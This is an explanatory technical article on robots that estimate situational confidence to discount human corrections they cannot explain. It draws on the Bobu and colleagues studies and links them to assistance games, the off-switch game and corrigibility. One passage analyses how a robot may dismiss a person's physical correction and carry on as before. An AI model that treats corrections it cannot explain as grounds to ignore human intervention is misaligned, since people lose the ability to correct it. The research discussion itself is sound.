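# Robots that distrust human corrections when their model of human objectives is misspecified

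## How robots learn objectives from human corrections

A robot arm that works beside people can treat a push from one of them as information about how that person wants the job done. This is called learning from corrections, a branch of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The method needs an advance list of the things a person might care about. If the person cares about something missing from the list, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion from the push. Newer designs detect the poor fit, treat the push as unreliable, and learn little or nothing from it. The problem also matters to AI safety researchers, because one proposal for keeping machines under human control relies on the machine being unsure what people want and therefore accepting correction.

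*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm that carries a cup over a table, passing close to a woman's body. She pushes the arm away from her. The robot does not measure its distance from people, but it does measure the cup's height above the table, and her push also lowers the cup a little. The robot infers that she wants the cup lower. For the rest of the movement, it carries the cup closer to the table but no farther from her.

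Traditional controllers avoid this mistake because they don't learn from corrections. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for robot arms that people touch, the arm yields like a spring while someone pushes it, then resumes its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that such a robot keeps its original plan however often someone pushes it, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Their alternative builds on the observation that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong.

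### Objectives, features and the noisily rational human

The objective is what the person wants from the task, written as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that can count towards the objective, such as height above the table. The robot adds up each feature along a path, and Φ(path) stands for the totals. The weights, θ, set how much each feature matters, and the cost of a path is the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. The robot tries to infer the weights for features that engineers have chosen.

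The hypothesis space is the set of all objectives the robot can consider. Suppose the cup robot weighs only smooth motion and height, and the weight on smooth motion is fixed. Its hypothesis space is then a single line of numbers, each representing how much she minds the cup being high. No point on the line represents "keep away from me". If that is what she wants, the robot's model is misspecified, meaning that the true objective is either outside what the model can represent or has been given probability zero. The two cases have the same effect in practice because Bayesian updating multiplies the starting probability by the evidence, so no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

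To get from a push to a set of weights, the robot also needs a model of how people choose their pushes. The usual one is the noisily rational human, who mostly picks good options and makes a mistake less often the more it would cost her:

P(input | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost includes both the effort of pushing and the cost of the resulting path under θ. If one push has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 2, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the lower-cost push at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β → ∞ the probability that she picks the lowest-cost push approaches 1.

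β can describe the robot's model as well as the person. A person pursuing something the robot cannot represent will look erratic to it, however sensible she is, so a low β can signal a poor model. Bobu and colleagues proposed this interpretation and developed it two years later in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They call β situational confidence, meaning the robot's estimate of how well its hypothesis space explains an input.

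Papers on this subject use β in opposite ways. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divide by β where the formula above multiplies by it, so in those papers β = 0 means a perfectly rational person and a large β means a random one. From here on, β always means situational confidence, which is high when the robot can explain the input well. T means the human noise level, the opposite quantity, which is zero for a perfectly rational person and increases the more random the robot takes her choices to be.

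### The update that trusts every push

The standard learning rule goes back to Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. A push lasts only a moment, so the robot first works out what whole path the person might have had in mind. It takes the planned path and bends it in the direction of the force, spreading the change smoothly over the neighbouring stretch. It then compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights:

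θ' = θ − α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α is the step size. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote the rule for rewards, with a plus sign; the cost version has a minus sign. If the corrected path has less of some feature than the planned one, the robot infers that the person wants less of that feature and raises its weight in the cost function.

The rule follows from the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. For candidate weights θ', the probability of the corrected path is approximately proportional to exp(−θ' · ΔΦ), where ΔΦ is the difference in features. The robot also assumes that the true weights lie near its current estimate θ, using a Gaussian prior with variance α. The most probable weights therefore maximise −θ' · ΔΦ − (θ' − θ)²/2α, and setting the slope to zero gives the update θ' = θ − αΔΦ. This derivation does not allow the robot to conclude that a push was about something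 other than the features in its model.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the cup. Let the robot measure height at ten points along its path, each 0.5 metres above the table, so that the planned total is 5.0. The woman pushes the arm sideways, and her hand also drags five of the points down by 8 centimetres, which makes the corrected total 4.6. With a starting weight of 0.2 on height and α = 0.5:

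θ' = 0.2 − 0.5 × (4.6 − 5.0) = 0.4

The weight on height has doubled. When the robot plans the rest of the movement, it gives up more smoothness to lower the cup. The push was meant to move the cup sideways, but the sum leaves out that part of it, so the new path runs as close to her as the old one. If she pushes again and her hand dips by the same amount, the weight rises to 0.6.

If the robot also has the feature it lacked, distance from her body, and the push raises that total from 3.0 to 4.0, the weight on distance moves from 0 to −0.5. A negative weight favors larger values, so the robot keeps its distance, as she wanted. But the weight on height still rises to 0.4 because her hand dipped. This is unintended learning, a change to the weights that the person did not mean to cause, and it happens even with a complete list of features. Losey and colleagues reduce it by letting each push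 change only the weight of the feature most closely tied to the correction. Here, that would be distance, and the weight on height would not change. The restriction does not protect the original robot, whose only candidate feature is height.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their rule with ten participants, who corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. With learning, participants pushed the arm with less effort and for less time than with impedance control. Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. In each task, the robot's objective contained velocity and the one feature that needed correcting. The researchers said they took the relevant features as given, and the results hold under that assumption.

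### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

Bajcsy's robot keeps one best guess at the weights. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning improves on this by keeping a probability distribution over all possible weights, so the robot can track its uncertainty and avoid drawing a firm conclusion from one push. Bobu and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem of misspecification, because the distribution only ranks the hypotheses against one another and does not test whether any of them is correct.

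Bayes' rule can hide the fact that none of a robot's hypotheses explains a correction well. Suppose the cup robot considers three hypotheses: the woman wants the cup lower, she does not mind its height, or she wants it higher. It starts with a probability of one third for each. She then pushes the robot mostly sideways, which is unlikely under all three. Let the probability of that push be 0.003 if she wants the cup lower, 0.002 if she does not mind and 0.001 if she wants it higher. Because the hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule divides each number by their sum, giving probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The robot would get the same result if the push were a hundred times more likely under every hypothesis, at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the result does not show that all three original numbers were tiny.

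If the robot treats each push as independent evidence, then after five such pushes it assigns an 88 per cent probability to her wanting the cup lower. The robot started out uncertain and has become confident of something false, and its uncertainty shrank with each push just as it would have if it were learning correctly.

Adding features to the robot's model helps only with the preferences that someone thought to include. Bobu and colleagues also favour richer models, but they doubt that any model will capture the motive behind every human action. They also warn that a robot that keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space from new data risks overfitting to the latest few observations. In their 2020 paper's example, the person wants the cup close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for table height. They propose that the robot estimate β from the person's input instead of using a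 value fixed in advance. When the estimate is close to zero, the push is about equally likely under every θ, so the robot's beliefs change little.

*The Specification Trap (2025)* draws a related but more fundamental distinction between being unsure which utility function a person has and being unsure whether they have one at all. The cup example doesn't depend on the second kind of doubt, because the woman has a definite preference that the robot cannot represent.

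### Assistance games, deference and corrigibility

This kind of learning is part of a larger model, the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. The robot then does best by watching, learning and helping, and the human does best by teaching. For years researchers could solve only toy versions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for building houses in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had fewer than 20. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra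 blocks. But each goal is an arrangement of blocks on a grid, so none can express a player's preference about the order in which the walls go up. The basic definition of the game excludes such a player, because it assumes that the true θ is drawn from the same prior that the robot holds.

Deference under uncertainty is the strategy of making a machine accept correction because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the standard argument for it. A robot arm that serves a woman but does not know whether she will like its path can gain by letting her decide, because whether she stops it or lets it continue, her choice is probably the better one for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this incentive to the robot's uncertainty about her preferences and its assumption that she is good at choosing in line with them. The argument needs both; a robot that thinks she acts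 at random, for example, learns nothing when she stops it.

A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe such a system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes people request through designated channels. Neither definition requires the system to do its job well, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a system can be corrigible without benefiting people, or the reverse. Inferring someone's goals doesn't make a robot corrigible either. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief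 on the wrong shape, it completes that shape whichever block the person places next, even though its hypothesis space includes the right one.

When the goal is outside that space, the definitions begin to conflict. In the example of the woman's push, the robot can correctly detect that it cannot explain the correction. Lazarski and Fisac expect such a robot to lose confidence and not act. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task could stop and ask, while one assisting at close quarters might reasonably dismiss the correction and carry on. In the second case, the arm gives way under her hand and then swings back to its old path beside her body, much as it would under plain impedance control. This is prudent for learning, because the robot avoids a false lesson about height, but troubling for corrigibility, because she intervened and the robot went on as before. A near-zero β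 fits both a person acting at random, whom the robot has little reason to obey, and a person with a clear wish that the robot's designers left out. Whether the robot should ignore her or yield depends on which of the two it is facing, and it may not be able to tell from the push alone.

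## How a robot measures whether it can explain a correction

To test whether any of the robot's hypotheses fits, Bobu and colleagues treat β, the situational confidence, as a second unknown. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights θ and confidence β, and each input updates all of them together:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Here b is the belief before the input and b′ is the belief after it. The middle term is the noisily rational formula.

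In an invented example, the cup robot considers two objectives, "lower" and "higher", and two values of β, 0 and 5. It starts with a probability of one quarter on each of the four combinations. The woman can push down, sideways or up. These pushes carry penalties of 0, 1 and 2 if she wants the cup lower, and 2, 1 and 0 if she wants it higher. She pushes sideways. At β = 5 that push has a probability of 0.7 per cent under either objective, while at β = 0 it has a probability of one third. After the update, β = 0 has 98 per cent of the probability, and "lower" and "higher" still have 50 per cent each. A downward push would have raised "lower" to 80 per cent, with most of that probability at β = 5.

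An input that is unlikely under every objective therefore moves probability towards low β and leaves the robot's belief about the objective almost unchanged.

### The origin in pedestrian prediction

The idea of interpreting β as a property of the model comes from work on robots that move among pedestrians. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone crossing a room while a woman walks to a spot the drone knows about. The drone's model leaves out a coffee spill on the floor. When she steps around the spill, a drone with a fixed, high β keeps predicting that she will walk straight on, and can fly dangerously close to her. Fisac and colleagues had the drone update a belief over about ten values of β each time it observed her move. As β falls, the predicted positions spread over more of the floor.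 The drone must keep the estimated probability of a collision below 1 per cent, so it gives her more room.

Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three simulated drones, one that estimated β and two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. In the coffee spill test, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, stayed farther from people than the other two, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β arrived several seconds earlier. When the model was complete, the three performed about equally well. The drone that estimated β also let its belief over β drift slowly back towards a uniform distribution, so that older observations counted for less and confidence could recover.

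Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, extended the safety analysis and flew a small quadcopter in the same space as a pedestrian. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) applies the estimate to several robots and people at once, and *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies it to cars. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep a joint belief over a person's goal and β, and produce 125 predictions a second on a graphics processor. The calculation stays manageable partly because the lists of possible goals and β values are short. In their example of a shopper in a grocery store, the goals are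 the locations of items on the shelves and β has three possible values.

Low confidence affects the person differently in the two settings. A drone that cannot explain a pedestrian's path keeps farther away from her, while an arm that cannot explain a push learns less from it and stays closer to its existing plan. The drone only has to stay out of the pedestrian's way, whatever her goal is, whereas a push concerns what the robot itself should be doing.

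### Why the weights need a fixed length

Because β multiplies the weighted cost, only the product of β and θ affects the robot's predictions. Weights of θ = (0.6, 0.8) with β = 10 give the same predictions as θ = (6, 8) with β = 1. If the weights can take any size, a low β could mean either that the robot explains the input badly or that it represents the same objective with larger weights.

Bobu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring θ to have length one, so the squares of its weights add up to one. The weights then represent only the features' relative importance, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour matches the objective. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in models of competing players, where assuming the wrong noise level leads to inferred rewards of the wrong size.

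Fixing the length makes values of β comparable across hypotheses, but a given value still has no universal meaning. Measuring every feature in centimetres instead of metres, for example, would make every cost a hundred times larger, and the same behaviour would correspond to a β a hundred times smaller. A designer therefore still has to find out what counts as a low β for a particular robot and task.

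### The full calculation for demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm through a complete movement. The robot can analyse the movement afterwards, so it has time to calculate the joint belief directly. Bobu and colleagues did this for a robot with three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop.

Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. Dropping the all-zero combination, rescaling the rest to length one and removing duplicates leaves 19 weight vectors. β can take nine values, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. The robot therefore spreads its belief over 171 pairs of a weight vector and a β value, starting with equal probability on each.

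To calculate how likely a demonstration is under one of these pairs, the robot compares it with other paths the person might have chosen. There are infinitely many, so Bobu and colleagues sampled 1,500 by drawing random weight vectors of length one and using a standard path planner to find a good path for each. The robot computes exp(−β × cost) for the demonstration and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over the 1,500 sampled paths. Bobu and colleagues say that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice. A different sample would give different probabilities, because the sample determines which paths count as realistic alternatives to the demonstration.

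Three demonstrations illustrate the result. The first was a computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. The robot placed the most probability on the correct weights and the highest available β. The second was a real person's demonstration with the same aim, which led to the same weights but a lower β because the person moved less exactly. The third was a computer-generated path that was perfect for keeping the cup away from a person's body, but the robot's model had no feature for distance from the body. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

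For each weight vector, the robot finds the most probable β. If all of these values fall below a threshold, it treats the demonstration as unexplained. The grid's 19 weight vectors contain no negative weights, so none of them can express a preference for keeping the cup well above the table, even though the robot measures the relevant feature.

### A shortcut for pushes

The robot doesn't have time for this calculation when a person pushes it during the task. The number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With three values per feature, three features give 27 combinations and ten give 59,049. For every combination and every β, the robot would also have to consider all the other pushes the person could have made and the path each would have produced. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to handle pushes 60 times a second, but replanning the path alone took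 longer than that allowed, so the robot ignored new forces until it had finished each update.

In their shortcut, the robot first estimates β from the push without considering θ, and then uses the estimate, β̂, to decide how far to change the weights.

Separating the two requires an assumption about how people choose a push. In the full model, the woman weighs the quality of the resulting path against her own effort, so that her cost is

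θ · Φ(corrected path) + λ‖u‖²

Here u is the push, written as a list of forces, ‖u‖² is its squared strength, and λ sets how much effort counts. The shortcut assumes she first chooses the feature values she wants, then looks for a push that produces them. The robot therefore compares her push only with other pushes that would have led to the same feature values. These all share the same θ · Φ, so that term cancels and only effort remains. Whatever her weights are, an approximately rational person should not push much harder than necessary to get the feature values she has chosen.

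Let u\* be the smallest push that would have produced the same feature change. After an approximation that replaces the sum over alternative pushes with a bell curve around u\*, the logarithm of the probability of her push is

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. The first term favours a low β if she wasted effort, and the second favours a high β. Setting the slope with respect to β to zero gives the balance between them:

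β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The bracketed term is the wasted effort. β̂ is large when this term is close to zero, meaning the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows about, and small when a much smaller push would have changed them by the same amount. In their first paper on the method, from 2018, Bobu and colleagues used the same formula without λ.

### Two pushes compared

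Suppose that the cup robot knows only about height and that pushes have two dimensions, sideways and vertical, so k = 2. Let λ = 1. Early in the movement the woman pushes the arm straight down with u = (0, −2), which has a squared strength of 4. Because of the way the arm's joints are bent, a push at a slight angle with a strength of 1.9 would have lowered the cup just as far, so ‖u\*‖² = 3.61. The wasted effort is 0.39, and

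β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.39) ≈ 2.6

Later, with the arm in a different position, she pushes it away from her body with u = (3, −0.5). The squared strength is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. The cup drops a little, and the smallest push that would have lowered it by the same amount is u\* = (0, −0.5), with a squared strength of 0.25. The wasted effort is 9, and

β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9) ≈ 0.11

If she had wanted the cup lower, nearly all the force in her second push would have been pointless. None of the robot's features can explain the sideways part.

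The formula also has a drawback, which is that it measures wasted effort in absolute terms and not as a share of the push. If the woman gives the same sideways push with a tenth of the force, the wasted effort falls to 0.09 and β̂ rises to about 11. A gentle sideways nudge therefore scores as better explained than a firm push almost straight down. If she pushes sideways twice as hard because the robot did not respond the first time, β̂ drops from 0.11 to 0.03, and her correction scores as even less well explained.

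### From β̂ to a smaller update

To use β̂, the robot needs to know which values are typical of pushes it can explain. Bobu and colleagues obtained these values from recorded pushes. They had told each participant what to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push. During the recordings, the arm followed a fixed path and learned nothing. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included different sets of features. The same push could serve as an example of an explained or unexplained correction, depending on whether the set included the feature the person was correcting.

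They then fitted one chi-squared distribution, a type of curve for positive quantities, to the β̂ values of the explained pushes and another to those of the unexplained ones. Starting from a probability of 50 per cent, Bayes' rule uses these curves to convert any new β̂ into a probability that the push is explained. If a value of 0.11 is nineteen times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, the probability is 5 per cent.

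The robot applies that probability to the old learning rule through a factor g between 0 and 1:

θ′ = θ − α × g × ΔΦ

where ΔΦ is the feature change and α the step size, as before. The factor compares two accounts of that change, g = A / (A + B), with

A = P(explained | β̂) × exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ)

B = P(unexplained | β̂) × √(ν/π) × exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

This is the form for a single feature. A covers the case where the person wanted the feature change, and B covers the case where the change was an accident unrelated to her objective. The higher ν is, the closer accidental changes usually stay to zero. The new weights θ′ appear on both sides of the update, so the robot solves it numerically. If the push is certainly explained, g is 1 and the update is the same as the rule that learns from every push. If it is certainly unexplained, g is 0 and the weights don't change.

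In the earlier cup example, the weight on height started at 0.2, α was 0.5 and a push changed the height total by −0.4. To isolate the effect of β̂, suppose both new pushes produce that same change. Suppose also that the fitted curves give a 95 per cent probability that the first push is explained and a 5 per cent probability that the second is, and that ν = 3.14, which corresponds to accidental changes of about 0.4.

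| Push | β̂ | Probability that it is explained | g | Weight on height after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight down | 2.6 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Mostly sideways | 0.11 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Either one, old rule | not used | not used | 1 | 0.40 |

The robot learns almost the full lesson from the first push and about a tenth of the false lesson from the second. The false lesson still accumulates. If the robot assesses each push separately, about eleven sideways pushes of this kind would double the weight on height, as a single push does under the old rule, and none of them would teach the robot to keep its distance from her.

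A real push often disturbs several features at once, so Bobu and colleagues calculate a separate β̂ for each feature, with its own u\* and its own pair of fitted curves. Computation grows only linearly with the number of features. Because this version estimates β without using θ, the weights no longer need to have length one, though they found that limiting the size of the weights made the robot's behaviour change more smoothly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual factor with a cut-off. The robot updates as usual when β̂ is above the cut-off. Otherwise it concludes that a feature is missing and asks for help before it learns from the correction.

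### Calibration

The method depends on two settings that the task does not determine. The first is λ, the weight on effort. Doubling λ halves every β̂ but leaves the resulting probabilities unchanged, because the researchers use the same λ when they fit the curves to the recorded pushes, which shifts the curves by the same factor. As long as the robot has these recordings, it needs only the relative size of β̂. The choice of λ would be a serious problem if the robot compared β̂ with a fixed standard instead.

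The other setting, ν, is harder to choose because errors in both directions have the same result. If ν is very low, accidental changes could be almost any size, so the probability of any particular change is tiny. If ν is very high, accidental changes should be almost exactly zero, so any change that happens looks impossible as an accident. In both cases B approaches zero, g approaches 1, and the robot learns from every correction, just as it would without the method. Bobu and colleagues advise designers to adjust ν on the recorded pushes until those the robot can explain change the weights properly and those it can't explain barely change them. They could not automate this step, and they warn that without the recordings both settings can strongly affect the result.

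Even a sensible ν can fail on an unusual push. With the settings from the table, including the 5 per cent probability that the push is explained, a sideways push could drag the cup down much farther and change the height total by −1.5. A change that large is so improbable as an accident that g rises above 0.99, and the weight on height jumps from 0.2 to about 0.95. The robot learns the false lesson even though it has correctly recognised the push as inefficient. Strong shoves are the most likely to cause this, and a person might give one after the robot has ignored gentler pushes.

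The demonstration version also needs a calibrated threshold below which β counts as low. Bobu and colleagues suggest running a few computer-generated demonstrations, some that the robot can explain and some that it cannot, and setting the threshold between the β values of the two groups.

Similar difficulties arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix β in advance and proposes varying it so that less reliable judgements count for less. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires an already known reward function, because the choices alone do not determine β. The instructions that Bobu and colleagues gave their participants similarly supply the true purpose of each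 push.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends underestimating β, the person's assumed level of rationality, rather than overestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the learner assigns to her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an estimate that is too high can rule out the true reward. An estimate that is too low mainly makes the learner more cautious. This advice concerns the accuracy of learning, but a low estimate has another drawback for a robot that is supposed to accept correction, because the robot also discounts pushes that it could have explained.

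### What a low β̂ leaves open

A low β̂ can result from a missing feature or a slip of the hand, but it can also mean that the robot misjudges how much effort a push takes. The term λ‖u‖² penalizes force equally in every direction, but a woman sitting beside the arm may find it easier to push across her body than to press down. If she wants the cup lower but pushes at an awkward angle because of where she is sitting, the robot treats her correction as unexplained even though it has the right feature.

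Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate an incomplete set of objectives from an incorrect model of how people choose. β̂ depends on the push only through the amount of wasted effort, so two pushes with the same waste get the same β̂ whatever the reason for it. One possible reason is an error in the corrected path. Following Losey and colleagues, the robot assumes that bending the planned path in the direction of the push reveals the path the person had in mind. If she had a differently shaped path in mind, the robot may compare her push with the wrong set of alternatives.

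A model of human choice usually contains some error. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. They work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Their analysis suggests that the ambiguity of β̂ is not just a defect of one estimator, since any method that infers objectives from behaviour has to assume some link between the two.

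Repeated pushes could help separate slips from real preferences, because slips go in different directions, while a real preference tends to produce similar pushes each time. But β̂ describes only one push at a time. Repetition also does not distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of effort, because both produce a pattern that repeats.

Other signals can narrow the possibilities. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, measure how much each feature varies across a set of demonstrations. A feature that people consistently care about should vary little, so if a feature varies widely, the demonstrations probably leave people's preference about it unclear. The robot can use this variation to choose which feature to ask about, which it cannot do from a low β̂, but it can only calculate the variation of features it already measures. In *Environment Edits as a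 Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people move objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. Any change in the features must then come from the moved object, whereas a push on the arm can change many features at once.

A high β̂ can also be misleading. If the woman pushes the arm straight down to keep the cup clear of a lamp that the robot does not know about, β̂ is high because her push is an efficient way to lower the cup. The robot then learns to carry the cup low everywhere, even where there is no lamp. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, calls this the method's greatest drawback and expects it to be worse in richer models, which are more likely to contain some hypothesis that fits a given input. She suggests using more varied input, because a wrong hypothesis that fits one push is less likely to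 fit many different ones. In this example, the robot would need to see what the woman does when the cup is nowhere near the lamp.

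## What the experiments with people found

Bobu and colleagues ran three studies of situational confidence, and in one of them people's demonstrations misled a robot in much the same way as in the lamp example. Each study had twelve participants and used the same seven-jointed robot arm. The 2018 paper reports two studies in which people pushed the robot, and the 2020 paper reports them again with the same statistics and adds the study of demonstrations. The results reflect the methods of the time, when the robots weighed a handful of features that engineers had written by hand, and the task was always to carry a cup.

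### Demonstrations

Each participant practised moving the arm by hand, then guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard across a laptop to just above a table. Bobu and colleagues told participants what to care about and chose the robot's features afterwards. In all four scenarios, the robot considered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers calculated the robot's belief after single demonstrations and after all twelve together.

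In the first scenario, participants kept the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the twelve demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights, while the other two came too close to the laptop. After all twelve, the robot was more certain of the correct weights than after one good demonstration, but the most probable β had fallen from 100, the top of the scale, to about 1.

The drop is so large because one value of β has to fit every demonstration. The best β for a set of demonstrations is approximately k divided by twice their average excess cost, which is the amount by which a demonstration's cost exceeds that of the best possible path. In an invented example with k = 2, ten demonstrations with an excess cost of 0.01 each give β = 100. Adding two careless ones with an excess cost of 6 each raises the average to about 1.01 and lowers β to about 1. A few poor demonstrations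 can therefore lower the robot's confidence a hundredfold even when it has the right features.

In the second scenario, participants kept the cup at a distance from their own bodies, a distance the robot's model did not measure. As with the computer-generated path, a single demonstration left the robot's belief spread over all the weights at low values of β. After all twelve demonstrations, even more of the probability was on the lowest values of β.

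The third scenario had the same aim, but the person was in a different position. Some participants' paths now avoided the laptop as well as their bodies. From such a demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and their demonstrations left the robot's confidence low. With all twelve combined, confidence was low overall and slightly higher for the laptop than for the alternatives.

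Bobu and colleagues call this a limitation but consider the inference reasonable, because the robot can still do the original task using the other feature. But if someone moves the laptop, the robot has no reason to keep the cup away from the person, and its high β does not indicate the problem.

The fourth scenario produced the opposite error. Participants kept the cup close to the table, which the robot did measure, but most single demonstrations were hard for it to interpret. The feature adds up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best path drops at once and then stays just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, a natural movement that looks like a poor attempt at the task when measured this way. Over ten points, an even descent from 50 centimetres to 5 gives a total of 2.75 metres, while an immediate drop gives 0.95. From one demonstration that the researchers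 examined closely, the robot found several sets of weights likely, but from all twelve together it inferred the correct set with reasonably high confidence.

More data helped in both difficult scenarios, but the twelve demonstrations came from twelve people with identical instructions. A household robot might get only one or two demonstrations from each person, and those people might want different things. Pooling their demonstrations could produce a low β even if the robot could represent each person's wishes. The study's evidence is also mostly descriptive. Bobu and colleagues plot the robot's beliefs and count successes only for the laptop scenario.

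### Recorded pushes

Bobu and colleagues used the pushes recorded in the second study to calibrate the method. In that study, twelve other people each pushed the arm once per run to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup.

On average, β̂ was significantly higher for pushes the robot could explain than for those it could not (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes had values close to zero. The values for explained pushes varied widely, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well people made their corrections. The unexplained pushes also changed the features the robot knew about by amounts too large to ignore, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

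The figure of 521 implies more than 500 values of β̂, which is surprisingly many for twelve people. Neither paper breaks the number down, but the researchers scored each push under several sets of features, and separately for each feature in a set. Three features can form seven sets, which contain twelve features in total, counting repeats, so one push could produce up to twelve values.

Values from the same push are not independent. If the researchers had averaged each person's scores into one value for explained pushes and one for unexplained pushes, the F test would have had 11 denominator degrees of freedom. An F of 9.91 would then give a p-value of about 0.009, although averaging would also have changed F. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from twelve people rather than hundreds of separate observations.

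A significant difference in averages also does not show how well β̂ classifies a single push. The reported statistics imply that whether the robot can explain a push accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂. This probably understates how useful the measure is, because β̂ becomes very large when almost no effort is wasted, and a few such values can dominate the variation. Neither paper reports the more useful figures, which are how often the robot accepts a push it cannot explain and how often it rejects one it can.

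### Corrections to a robot that learns

The live study tested whether estimating β improves learning. Bobu and colleagues recruited six women and six men aged 18 to 30 from their campus. Ten had a technical background, and none had worked with the robot before. Every participant corrected two versions of the robot, one that trusted every push and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

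In all four tasks, the robot took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of error, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first watched the faulty movement and then the one they were supposed to teach. After a practice round, they did two recorded rounds with each version. When the feature was missing, they were also told to correct any other unwanted changes that appeared.

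The researchers measured regret, the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). The benefit therefore depended on whether the feature was missing (F(1,187) = 6.77, p = 0.0101), as the theory predicts.

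The second measure was the total distance the weights travelled during learning. Suppose a false lesson raises the weight on height from 0.2 to 0.6, and the person then pushes the cup back up until the weight returns to 0.2. The final weight is correct, but it has travelled 0.8 and the person had to undo the robot's mistake. The weights travelled significantly less when the robot estimated β with a missing feature (p = 0.0025), but the difference was not significant with a known feature (p = 0.1584).

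An example in the 2020 paper explains these numbers. A person keeps turning the cup upright, but the robot's model includes only the cup's distance from the table. The robot that trusts every push repeatedly changes the weight on that distance, and its path begins to oscillate. The robot that estimates β barely changes the weight and moves smoothly. When the person pushes the cup towards the table instead, both robots learn the correct weight.

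For known features, Bobu and colleagues predicted that estimating β would be no worse than trusting every push. They tested for a difference and found none, but with twelve people the test could have missed a moderate disadvantage. A non-inferiority test would have addressed the prediction directly by checking whether any disadvantage was smaller than a stated margin.

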